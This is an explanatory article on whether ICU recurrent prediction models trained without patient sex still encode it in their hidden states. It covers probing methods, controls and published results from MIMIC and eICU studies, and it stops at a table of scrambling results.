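# Do intensive care prediction models encode a patient's sex when it was never an input, and does that explain accuracy gaps between women and men?

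## What are recurrent clinical models, and why is sex sometimes left out of them?

A recurrent clinical model is a neural network that processes a hospital patient's record in time order and updates its prediction as new measurements arrive. These models are usually used in the intensive care unit (ICU), where staff monitor very sick patients around the clock and records grow quickly. A model might estimate the chance that a patient will die in hospital, or how badly the organs will be failing a day later. Some developers leave the patient's sex out of the inputs in the hope that the model will treat women and men alike. But a second, much smaller model can often predict the patient's sex from the numbers inside the network. Whether this is related to differences in accuracy between women and men is a separate and harder question.

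### An ICU stay as a table

Bedside monitors produce far more data than hospitals keep, and the data they keep is mostly in the form of a table. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a "flowsheet" that holds most of the bedside documentation. Each column is a time, usually an hour, and each row is a kind of observation, such as heart rate. Laboratory results and treatments have their own rows. *Dynamic Mortality Risk Predictions in Pediatric Critical Care Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Aczon, Ledbetter and colleagues, 2017) represents each stay in a Los Angeles children's ICU as a table with about 300 rows.

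Most of the cells are empty. A nurse may chart the heart rate every hour while the laboratory tests the blood once or twice a day, and many tests are never done. A network needs a number in every cell, so researchers have to choose how to fill the gaps. Aczon and colleagues entered zero for a drug or intervention with no record at that time. For a vital sign or blood test, they carried the last value forward until the next reading. If a patient never had a given test, they entered zero throughout, which represented the average of the training patients because they had rescaled the data.

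These choices assume, as Aczon and colleagues state, that staff measure more often when something is happening to a patient. That is reasonable, but it means the pattern of filled and empty cells also carries information. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, cites a study of two large Boston hospitals in which the ordering and timing of laboratory tests tracked survival more closely than the results did. Barlas also notes that recorded times are approximate. An observation a nurse made at 4:23 may appear in the record at 4:00, a habit left over from paper charts.

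### From the table to a prediction

Call the column of numbers for hour $t$ by the name $x_t$. The network keeps a summary of the patient so far, a list of numbers known as the hidden state, $h_t$. Each hour it combines the old summary with the new column:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ has the same weights at every hour and for every patient. In its plainest version it multiplies $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ by tables of weights, adds the results and squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A second step, the readout, turns the summary into a probability:

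$$p_t = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $w \cdot h_t + b$ is −2, the predicted risk is about 12%. If the patient gets worse overnight and the sum rises to 0, the predicted risk is 50%. Aczon and colleagues plot this kind of predicted risk over time for two children. One child's risk rose over a day of slow decline that ended in death, while the other's began very high and fell over a week of recovery.

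The two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates to $f$. Gates are learned values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new reading to add. With them, a reading from the first hour can still affect the summary on the third day.

To train the network, developers run thousands of past stays through it, compare $p_t$ with what happened, and adjust all the weights to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't specify what any number in $h_t$ represents. The hidden state can be large (512 numbers in one LSTM described below), and it may hold a good deal of information about the patient that the developers didn't intend it to store.

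### What the models predict, and from whose records

Death in hospital is the most common target. Another is the SOFA score, which uses routine measurements to rate how badly each of the main organ systems is failing and adds the ratings into a total from 0 to 24. Models also predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and circulatory failure, in which the organs no longer get enough blood.

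In *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2023) trained models to predict death from the first 48 hours of a stay. They left a 6-hour gap before the outcome so that the inputs would not include signs of a death already under way. Every hour, the models also forecast the SOFA score 24 hours ahead.

Much of this research relies on two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU. MIMIC comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current version, released in October 2024, covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). In an earlier version, women accounted for 44.2% of ICU stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). eICU covers more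 hospitals over a shorter period, with 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard and colleagues). The Boston hospital takes no part in the programme behind eICU, so a researcher can train a model on one database and test it on patients from the other. This is useful because a Boston teaching hospital may differ from other hospitals in its patients or its measurement practices.

### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

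Four measures recur in these papers, and most papers report the AUROC (sometimes written AUC) first. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The LSTM of Aczon and colleagues reached 0.934 at the twelfth hour, which means that in about 93 of every 100 pairs of one child who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the child who died. PRISM 3, an established clinical score, reached 0.880 on the same children. An ordinary neural network with the same clinical data but no memory of earlier hours reached 0.888, which gives a rough idea of what the recurrence adds.

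Ward staff respond to alarms rather than rankings, and an alarm needs a threshold. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients die, roughly the death rate in MIMIC's ICUs, and the alarm sounds whenever a patient's predicted risk is above 20%.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who set off the alarm. If it sounds for 90 of the 120 who die, sensitivity is 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event who set it off. If it sounds for 88 of the 880 survivors, the rate is 10%.

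Even with those respectable figures, nearly half of the 178 alarms are for patients who survive.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients given a 20% risk of death, about 20 should die. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV and lists its high calibration error for death as a limitation.

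The differences between these measures matter when comparing women and men. If a model halved every woman's predicted risk, its AUROC among women would stay the same, because halving doesn't change their order. But at the same alarm threshold, it would miss more of the women who die, and its risk percentages would be wrong for every woman.

### Recurrent networks in 2026

Much of the research has moved from recurrent networks to transformers, a newer design that compares the entries in a record with one another directly instead of passing everything through one running summary. State-space models such as Mamba, which are also newer, do keep a running summary, but they update it in a simpler way that lets a computer work out many steps at once. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested their method on five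 ICU models, none of them an LSTM or a GRU. Four used attention, the transformer's comparing operation, and the fifth combined attention with Mamba.

The older networks are still used. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a fairness study from October, used a two-layer LSTM as its base model for predicting death in MIMIC-IV. In the related field of blood-pressure estimation, *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes LSTMs and GRUs as widely used, but notes that they must process a sequence one step at a time and may lose track of patterns over very long stretches.

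On ICU stays of ordinary length, recurrent models seem to be about as accurate as newer designs. Liao and Voldman trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same data and got AUROCs for death of 0.881 and 0.890 respectively, with overlapping margins of error. The LSTM did very slightly better on the SOFA score. Researchers can also test the internal representations of the newer designs for sex, so the question of whether a model encodes sex applies to them too.

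### Leaving sex out

Sex is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Fairness through unawareness is the practice of leaving such an attribute out of the inputs in the hope that the model will then treat groups alike. A model that isn't given sex cannot apply an explicit rule about women. The developer only has to delete a column, and nobody has to decide which of the measures above should be equal. Including demographic fields also carries a real risk. Barlas cites earlier work in which deep learning models on MIMIC-IV relied on these fields to predict death and treated groups differently.

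Leaving sex out also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, at least on one task. Liao and Voldman added 18 facts about each patient, including sex, age and race, to a model that had forecast SOFA scores from measurements alone. Its typical error stayed at 1.69 to 1.70 points, regardless of how they added the facts.

Some clinical models include sex as an input and others don't. The LSTM in *Beyond Demographic Balance* takes demographic fields as inputs. Among the simpler calculators that doctors use every day, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, found that 84 of 821 take sex or gender as an input. One of these estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat and counts sex towards the score. Researchers sometimes leave sex out for fairness, but some do it to see how well the measurements predict by themselves.

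The old objection to unawareness is that other inputs can stand in for the missing one. For example, a lender that deletes race but keeps the postcode may still have most of the same information. Liao and Voldman cite work on "fairness through awareness" to argue that removing a sensitive column from hospital data does not guarantee that the information is gone. ICU data include many measurements that could reveal sex, such as blood tests whose normal ranges differ between women and men, and Liao and Voldman could predict recorded sex from the measurements alone.

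I think this objection shows that unawareness is not a guarantee, but it leaves open whether the stand-ins do any harm. Either way, the hospital has to keep patients' sex in its records, or nobody can check how the model performs for women.

### What the sex field records

The databases record sex only as an entry in a form, which some papers call sex and others gender, though the discussion above treats it as a known fact about each patient. The documentation for MIMIC's *patients table* defines the entry as "the genotypical sex of the patient", while Johnson and colleagues, describing the same database, call it "administrative gender". Barlas points out that the hospital can hardly have run a genetic test on everyone, and that the entry might come from an identity document, a form the patient filled in or a clerk's impression.

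A lone sex field may hold the sex assigned at birth, the one used for billing, or the patient's gender identity, and a researcher usually can't tell which. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) calls this problem "sex confusion". Many transgender patients have changed the entry, sometimes to get respectful treatment, and others have not. MIMIC keeps the entry in a table for information that stays the same for life, so its design rules out such changes. Intersex patients, whose bodies do not fit the standard definition of either sex, get no category of their own. The eICU field is a little looser, since the database's *patient* page allows "Unknown", "Other" or a blank entry. Liao and Voldman found unknown entries for 0.1% of eICU patients and dropped them.

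Hospital records often lack information about sex and gender beyond a patient's legal sex. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million patients at a Massachusetts hospital group, which had a legal sex on file for all of them but gender identity or sex assigned at birth for only 20%.

A small number of ambiguous entries probably has little effect on an average over tens of thousands of patients. The ambiguity matters much more for transgender and intersex patients, because comparing "F" with "M" doesn't show how well a model works for them. The letter is also a rough guide to biology for everyone else. Albert and Delano give the example of women before and after menopause, who share an "F" but have quite different oestrogen levels.

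### Encoded, used, unequal

Discussions of sex in these models tend to run three questions together.

A model encodes sex if a probe, a small classifier trained on the finished model's hidden states, can predict the sex of new patients better than chance.

Is it used? A model uses the encoded information if changing that information alone, with the rest of the hidden state held fixed, changes the predictions. Encoding does not settle this, and the readout formula shows why. The prediction depends on $h_t$ only through the single number $w \cdot h_t$. If the trace of sex sits in a combination of numbers to which $w$ gives no weight, a probe can find it and the risk at that hour will be the same without it. (It might still affect later hours, by way of $f$.)

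Whether a model serves women worse is a question about the subgroup gap, the difference between women and men in a stated measure such as sensitivity. This gap can be measured only by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group. A model could use sex and be more accurate for everybody, because the same blood result can mean different things in a woman and a man. A model with no trace of sex could still miss more of the women who die if their illness was recorded less well. Liao and Voldman, who found sex encoded in every model they tested, write that learning such information need not lead to unfair consequences but may be a source of harm in some circumstances.

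## How is a hidden state tested for sex?

To test a hidden state, researchers train a second, smaller model, called a probe, on the hidden states of the finished model. The method comes from research on language models, where the attribute tested for is usually grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the early work, including a 2016 test of the hidden states of a recurrent translation network. Most of the evidence on how probes can mislead also comes from language research, and it applies to patient data with some adjustment.

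### The procedure

The researcher divides the patients into three sets and then takes four steps:

1. Train the clinical model on the first set, without sex among the inputs, and freeze it so that its weights never change again.
2. Run the second set through the frozen model and save each patient's hidden state next to the sex field from the record.
3. Fit the probe to predict sex from those hidden states.
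4. Run the third set through the frozen model and compare the probe's predictions with the sex field.

If the model's weights could still change, fitting the probe would add information about sex to the hidden state, and the test would detect that added information. The second set is separate because the model has already learned from the outcomes of the first and may have fitted the peculiarities of those patients, which would make their hidden states slightly different from a new patient's. A researcher with too few patients can reuse the first set in step 3, but the third set has to be new to both the model and the probe. Liao and Voldman kept one test set for both stages for this reason.

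### A logistic-regression probe

The simplest probe has the same form as the readout that predicts death. For patient $i$ with hidden state $h_i$, it gives a probability that the record lists the patient as female:

$$q_i = \text{sigmoid}(v \cdot h_i + c)$$

The weights $v$ and the constant $c$ are new, and the researcher fits them to sex alone. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the sex field is "F" and 0 if it is "M". Fitting means finding the $v$ and $c$ that make this loss as small as possible over the $n$ patients in the second set:

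$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_i \log q_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-q_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

For example, if a hidden state has only three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 0.2), with $v$ = (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and $c$ = −0.3, the sum is 1.2 and $q$ is about 0.77. The patient then adds 0.26 to the total inside the average if she is a woman, but 1.46 if he is a man, because the loss is much larger for confident mistakes. The last term penalizes large weights, which would let the probe fit chance patterns in the sample. The researcher sets its strength $\lambda$ without looking at the third set.

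The usual score is AUROC, which here means the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher $q$ than a randomly chosen man. Accuracy would overstate how well the probe detects sex. Men made up 56.6% of the stays that Liao and Voldman took from MIMIC, so a probe that always predicted "male" would be 56.6% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

### How powerful should the probe be?

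A logistic probe can detect sex only if the hidden state encodes it along a single direction. For a hidden state of 512 numbers, the probe fits 513 weights. Liao and Voldman used a probe with an extra layer of 128 units, which has about 66,000 weights and can also detect nonlinear patterns. However, a probe with that many weights may score well more because of what it learned itself than because of what the model learned.

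Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the internal states of the language model ELMo. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

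| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, usual size | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The usual multilayer probe scored a tenth of a point higher than a linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that linear probes are the safer default.

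Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy, which is always to use the strongest probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information $I(s;h)$, the amount by which the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Leaving out the $\lambda$ term, a probe's expected loss on new patients puts a floor under it:

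$$I(s;h) \ge H(s) - \text{loss}$$

Here $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about a patient's sex without the hidden state, about 0.68 nats when 43.4% of patients are women. If a linear probe reduces the loss to 0.50, the hidden state holds at least 0.18 nats of information about sex. If a multilayer probe reduces it to 0.45, the hidden state holds at least 0.23. A better probe can only raise this lower bound, so on this view there is no reason to limit the probe's complexity.

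The strongest probe is the best test of whether someone could recover sex from the hidden state by any means. A linear probe is a closer match for testing whether the death prediction might draw on sex, because the readout is also linear. Fitting both takes little extra work once the hidden states are saved.

### Which hour, which layer, which patients

The hidden state at the last hour is computed from the whole record, and the model uses it to make the final prediction. Averaging the states over all hours may give a higher score on the test for sex simply because a patient's sex stays the same while heart rate and blood pressure change, so averaging cancels some of the noise. The average can also include information about sex that was in the state on the first day but gone by the third.

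A probe's score also depends on how much of the record it covers. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, averaged the internal states of a transformer trained on hospital records and used them to predict death. On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was 0.914 from the first 48 hours and 0.975 from the full stay, since entries near the end, such as orders for comfort care, can reveal the outcome. Some entries, such as a pregnancy test, may also reveal sex, and a longer record will contain more of them, so two probe scores are comparable only if they cover the same hours.

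Many networks also stack several recurrent layers. Liao and Voldman's LSTM had three, and they probed the last, whose output goes to the readout. Comparing layers by probe accuracy alone can mislead. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but much lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Its higher accuracy may have come from the probe memorising words more easily from that layer.

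How the data are split is the choice most likely to spoil a result. MIMIC-IV has far more ICU stays than patients, so many patients appear more than once. If one of a woman's stays is in the probe's training data and another is in the test data, the probe can match her unusual kidney results across the two and repeat the sex recorded in training. Splitting by patient prevents this by keeping all of a person's stays on the same side. Yeo and colleagues split MIMIC this way. Liao and Voldman do not specify in their main text whether they split by patient or by stay. If they split by stay, their scores may be somewhat too high.

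### What the controls rule out

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with.

One control is to train a separate model to predict sex directly from the raw measurements. The frozen network computes $h$ from the measurements $x$ with fixed weights, so $h$ cannot contain anything about a new patient's sex that $x$ lacks. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(s;h) \le I(s;x)$. Pimentel and colleagues use it to show that a language model's internal states hold no more information about grammar than the sentence itself, which makes the purpose of a probe less clear. A network can, however, make information easier to extract. If a probe on the hidden state outscores a model on the raw inputs, the raw-input model was too weak or the difference is due to chance. Liao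 and Voldman ran this control and found that the raw measurements predicted sex slightly better than any hidden state did.

Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same shape, with random weights, shows how high the score would be without any training. It can be nearly as high, because a random mixture of the inputs still contains much of their information. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network, against 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. So if a probe scores the same on an ICU model and its untrained counterpart, there is no evidence that learning to predict death made sex any easier to find.

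Even a clear gap between the two would not prove that sex was useful for the task. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the model, but probes could still learn to predict it. Researchers could run a similar test in intensive care by training a mortality model on men alone and then probing it with patients of both sexes.

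To check for leaks between the training and test sets, the researcher shuffles the sex labels among patients, keeps each patient's new label the same across all of their stays, and refits the probe. The AUROC on the test set should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, some patients are probably in both sets.

A finer version shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models. There, a probe could score well by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state comes from. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks every other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC higher than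 this second control on average.

For an ICU model, the ward could replace the position. Shuffling the sex labels within each ward preserves that ward's share of women, so the control score measures how well a probe can predict sex from the ward alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes low selectivity, meaning a small difference between the real and control scores, as inconclusive. Such a result would therefore not show that the hidden state lacks further information about sex.

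### How much of the score is diagnosis?

Women and men in intensive care differ in more than sex. Suppose a heart surgery ward and a general ward have 1,000 patients each, and men make up 70% of the first and 50% of the second. If the hidden state recorded only the ward, a probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.60. The model would then encode sex, but this wouldn't show that it had learned anything about female and male bodies. Matching addresses this by comparing women and men of about the same age, with the same diagnosis and on the same ward. Liao and Voldman took a small step towards this by repeating their test on sepsis patients only, and the scores fell only slightly.

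The most detailed evidence on this point comes from pathology. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, studied 1.3 million slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients in New York. They used a frozen image model to turn each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict the patient's recorded sex. The classifier is effectively a probe, though larger than logistic regression. They split the data by patient and tested 19 kinds of tissue.

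They trained the classifier in four ways: on the cases as they came, with women and men equally represented, in random pairs of one woman and one man, and in pairs from the same group of diagnoses. These are the AUROCs for sex:

| Tissue | As they came | Balanced | Random pairs | Same-diagnosis pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Lymph node | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.827 |
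| Bone and joint | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Stomach | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
| Average of 19 | 0.828 | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.697 |

For bone marrow, paired training lowered the result from 0.773 to 0.607, whether the pairs shared a diagnosis or were random. The fall therefore came from the change in training rather than from matching on diagnosis. Under the study's sampling rules, each pass through the bone marrow data covered roughly 9,000 cases in ordinary training and only about 1,000 in paired training. Pairing also changed how the classifier updated its weights.

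The difference between the last two columns is the effect of diagnosis. It was zero in bone marrow, 0.027 in lymph nodes and 0.035 in bone and joint, where it accounted for almost a quarter of the classifier's score above chance.

Chen and colleagues also left the original classifier unchanged and ranked women only against men with similar diagnoses. The AUROC fell by 0.01 on average. It fell from 0.960 to 0.927 in lymph nodes and did not fall in bone marrow. Lymph nodes had by far the strongest link between diagnosis and sex, probably because surgeons often remove them when treating breast cancer.

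These figures are for tissue, and the share that comes from diagnosis could be larger or smaller in ICU records. Groups based on the wording of a diagnosis are also broad, so some confounding will remain. ICU researchers still need to compare a matched probe with an unmatched one trained in the same way on the same amount of data. Otherwise, they may attribute a drop to diagnosis when it came from having less data.

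### Why a weak probe does not prove absence

Suppose one number in the hidden state is near +1 for half of the women, near −1 for the other half, and near 0 for men. A linear probe on that number gets an AUROC of 0.5, because half of the women have higher values than the men and half have lower values. A probe that could square the number would separate women from men perfectly.

Recurrent networks sometimes store information in ways that linear methods miss. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in the hidden state, repeated at least 95% of sequences without error, so their hidden states must have contained the symbols. Yet swapping one symbol for another by changing a linear part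 of the state essentially never worked. The networks had stored each position in the sequence at a different scale, and a swap at the right scale worked 83% to 87% of the time. In networks with 512 or more numbers in the hidden state, the linear method worked in at least 91% of cases.

Sex is a single fact that doesn't change during a stay, so a model may store it linearly more easily than it would store nine symbols in order. Still, a linear probe's score near 0.5 shows only that this kind of probe could not detect sex at that layer and hour with that many patients. A multilayer probe is the obvious next test.

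### An invented example

A hospital has 10,000 ICU patients, 44% of them women. It trains a GRU to predict death on 6,000 patients, fits its probes on another 2,000 and tests them on the remaining 2,000. The model on the raw measurements predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the probe on the trained network and 0.74 for the probe on an untrained copy. With 2,000 test patients, each figure has an uncertainty of about ±0.02.

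The measurements therefore reveal sex quite well, the trained network keeps most of that information, and training made it easier to find than a random network would. Other results would have meant other things:

| Raw inputs | Trained | Untrained | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | Training made sex easier to extract |
| 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | The network passes sex along, with no sign that training mattered |
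| 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.74 | Training discarded most of the trace or put it where a linear probe can't find it |
| 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | The raw-input model was too weak, since the true ceiling must be at least as high as the best probe |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Probes of this kind find almost no trace of sex in the measurements |

The hospital then shuffles sex within each combination of ward and diagnosis and refits the probe on the trained network. The refitted probe scores 0.61. Ward and diagnosis could account for some of the original 0.83, but the 0.22 difference between the scores has to come from something else, such as blood results or age. None of these scores measures whether the network uses the trace of sex to predict death.

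### What sparse autoencoders add

A probe's weights seldom show which measurements the trace of sex comes from. A sparse autoencoder may help. This small network rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will match something a clinician would recognise. Sainsbury and colleagues turned states of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. One feature responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white cell count. The method of Yeo and colleagues also ties each feature to a few measurements and particular stretches of the stay. In principle it could show that a trace of sex comes from, say, one blood test on the first day, though their main text does not examine sex.

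Rewriting hidden states as sparse features loses information. Using the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV stays, Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death with an AUROC of 0.836 from the sparse features and 0.914 from the original states. The number of entries in each record alone gave 0.864. A faint trace of sex could be lost in the same way. The features are also unstable, as only 21% reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points. Yeo and colleagues got steadier results, with 77% overlap in the measurements behind their features when they repeated the whole process.

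Sparse features also don't make better probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) added them to a set of standard methods, including logistic regression, and selected one method for each of 113 classification tasks with language models. Under ordinary conditions, the selection procedure chose sparse features on only 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. To find out whether a model encodes sex, an ordinary probe on the full hidden state is the better tool. A sparse autoencoder is worth using only afterwards, to look for the measurements responsible.

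## Do ICU models trained without sex encode it, and which measurements give it away?

Two groups have probed recurrent ICU models for sex, and both recovered it. Liao and Voldman used a small multilayer probe in 2023, and a team based mainly at Oxford used a linear one in 2024. No one appears to have repeated the test on a recurrent ICU model since. Neither group identified which measurements the models' information about sex comes from. The most likely sources are body size, a few blood tests and habits of care, and modest sex differences in each would be enough to produce scores as high as theirs.

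### Nine models trained without sex

Liao and Voldman used all 38,766 adult stays in MIMIC-IV that lasted between one and ten days. They trained three kinds of network on the measurements alone: an LSTM, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the record and uses only the current and earlier hours. They trained each kind separately to predict death, to forecast the SOFA score, and to forecast that score using only the 18,327 stays in which the patient had sepsis. They fitted a separate probe for sex to each of the nine models, then ran eICU patients through the same networks and probes without retraining.

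| Trained to predict | Network | AUROC for sex, MIMIC-IV | AUROC for sex, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | LSTM | 0.832 | 0.714 |
| Death | Convolutional | 0.827 | 0.701 |
| Death | Transformer | 0.851 | 0.729 |
| SOFA | LSTM | 0.827 | 0.715 |
| SOFA | Convolutional | 0.840 | 0.721 |
| SOFA | Transformer | 0.844 | 0.725 |
| SOFA, sepsis only | LSTM | 0.826 | 0.654 |
| SOFA, sepsis only | Convolutional | 0.823 | 0.656 |
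| SOFA, sepsis only | Transformer | 0.831 | 0.668 |

The choice of task and network made little difference on MIMIC-IV. A separate model trained to predict sex from the raw measurements reached 0.857. Predicting sex from the LSTM trained to predict death therefore achieved about 93% of that model's margin above chance, although the LSTM was not trained to predict sex.

Liao and Voldman give margins of about ±0.004 for the MIMIC-IV scores. Margins that narrow would require roughly as many test patients as the whole cohort has stays, so the real uncertainty is probably two or three times as large. The small differences between networks therefore deserve little weight.

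The probes also recovered attributes other than sex. They used the same LSTM's hidden state to predict whether a patient was 67 or older (AUROC 0.860), whether the record listed the patient as Black or white (0.799), and whether the patient had severe liver disease (0.932). The hidden state looks more like a general description of the patient than a summary of the risk of death.

Liao and Voldman did not probe an untrained network, try a linear probe or test whether the models use the information they encode about sex. Their results therefore show only that the models encode this information.

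### The drop at other hospitals

The LSTM's score for sex fell from 0.832 in Boston to 0.714 on eICU, the largest drop among the seven attributes in the paper's main results. Age fell from 0.860 to 0.767 and race from 0.799 to 0.763, while diabetes rose from 0.809 to 0.858.

One explanation is that the probe relied partly on local practices. Suppose the Boston hospital sends heart surgery patients, most of them men, to a unit with its own schedule of blood tests. That schedule would help the probe identify sex only in Boston, whereas haemoglobin tends to be lower in women at every hospital. If so, the 0.714 comes mostly from biology and from practices that American hospitals share.

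The drop could also come from the network. Another hospital may chart different measurements or chart them at different times, and a frozen network may then still encode sex, but in a part of the hidden state that the Boston probe doesn't use.

A third possible explanation is the pooling of patients from many hospitals. If one hospital's routines raise the probe's output for all of its patients, its men may score as more "female" than another hospital's women, even though the probe ranks patients well within each hospital. Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.83 to 0.71, because the shift between hospitals would have to be larger than the spread among patients of the same sex within one hospital.

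Refitting only the probe on eICU patients would help separate these explanations. If the score returned to about 0.83, the network had kept the information, but the old probe did not match how the network represented it in eICU patients. Liao and Voldman ran a related test, training the whole chain on eICU. Scores ranged from 0.697 to 0.878 on new eICU patients and from 0.692 to 0.884 on MIMIC-IV, but these ranges cover several attributes, and the main text does not report sex separately. A hospital that wants to test a model should fit a probe on its own patients, because a low score from a probe fitted elsewhere may only mean that the probe does not work well on them.

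### Why adding sex did not improve the SOFA forecast

Liao and Voldman tried adding their 18 fixed facts to the convolutional sepsis model at the start, in the middle, at the end and at several points at once. None of these helped. When they penalised large weights in the layers that handled these facts, the weights shrank by a factor of 100 to 10 million. They think both results suggest that the measurements already contain the fixed facts.

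That may be right, but the results would look the same if sex simply didn't matter for this task. Tomorrow's organ failure depends heavily on today's, which the model can already infer. The SOFA score also applies the same creatinine cut-offs to women and men, so calculating it doesn't require the patient's sex. The experiment could also easily have missed an improvement of 1% or 2%, because the margin was about ±0.05 on an error of 1.69 points.

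A better test would start with a model given only a few measurements, chosen to reveal almost nothing about sex. If adding sex improved that model but made no difference to one with the full set of measurements, the full set probably already provided the same information. If adding sex helped neither model, it was irrelevant to the forecast.

### A linear probe on three databases

In *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention*, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report the linear test that Liao and Voldman left out. They wanted hospitals to be able to share scrambled records that would still train a useful model but reveal less about the patients.

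They used three datasets:

- MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC, with 21,156 stays and death as the target.
- The PhysioNet 2012 challenge, with 8,000 stays and death as the target.
- eICU, with 122,588 stays and acute respiratory failure as the target, predicted from the first 12 hours.

The PhysioNet patients come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC, so the three datasets represent two sources rather than three.

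On each dataset they trained five networks: an LSTM with 256 units, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They then fitted a single linear layer to predict recorded gender from each network's penultimate layer, the list of numbers that feeds the final readout. The linear layer could predict gender for all five networks on all three datasets. The same method recovered 25 diagnoses from the MIMIC-III models with an average AUROC of about 0.7. Some of these, such as chronic disorders of blood fats, had almost no link with death, so the networks were encoding information their task didn't need.

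Thakur and colleagues plot the gender scores for each network but do not state them in the text. They do state how much the scores fell, on average, when they trained the networks on scrambled data. They scrambled the data in two ways. Random projection cuts each signal into four-hour pieces and multiplies each piece by a fixed table of random numbers. Quantum encoding passes each piece through a small simulated quantum circuit with random settings.

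| Dataset | Scrambling | Fall in gender score | Fall in clinical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Quantum | 20.1% | 3.5% |
| MIMIC-III | Projection | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Quantum | 22.7% | 5.1% |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Projection | 28.2% | 22.4% |
| eICU | Quantum | 23.1% | 2.1% |
| eICU | Projection | 31.1% | 12.5% |

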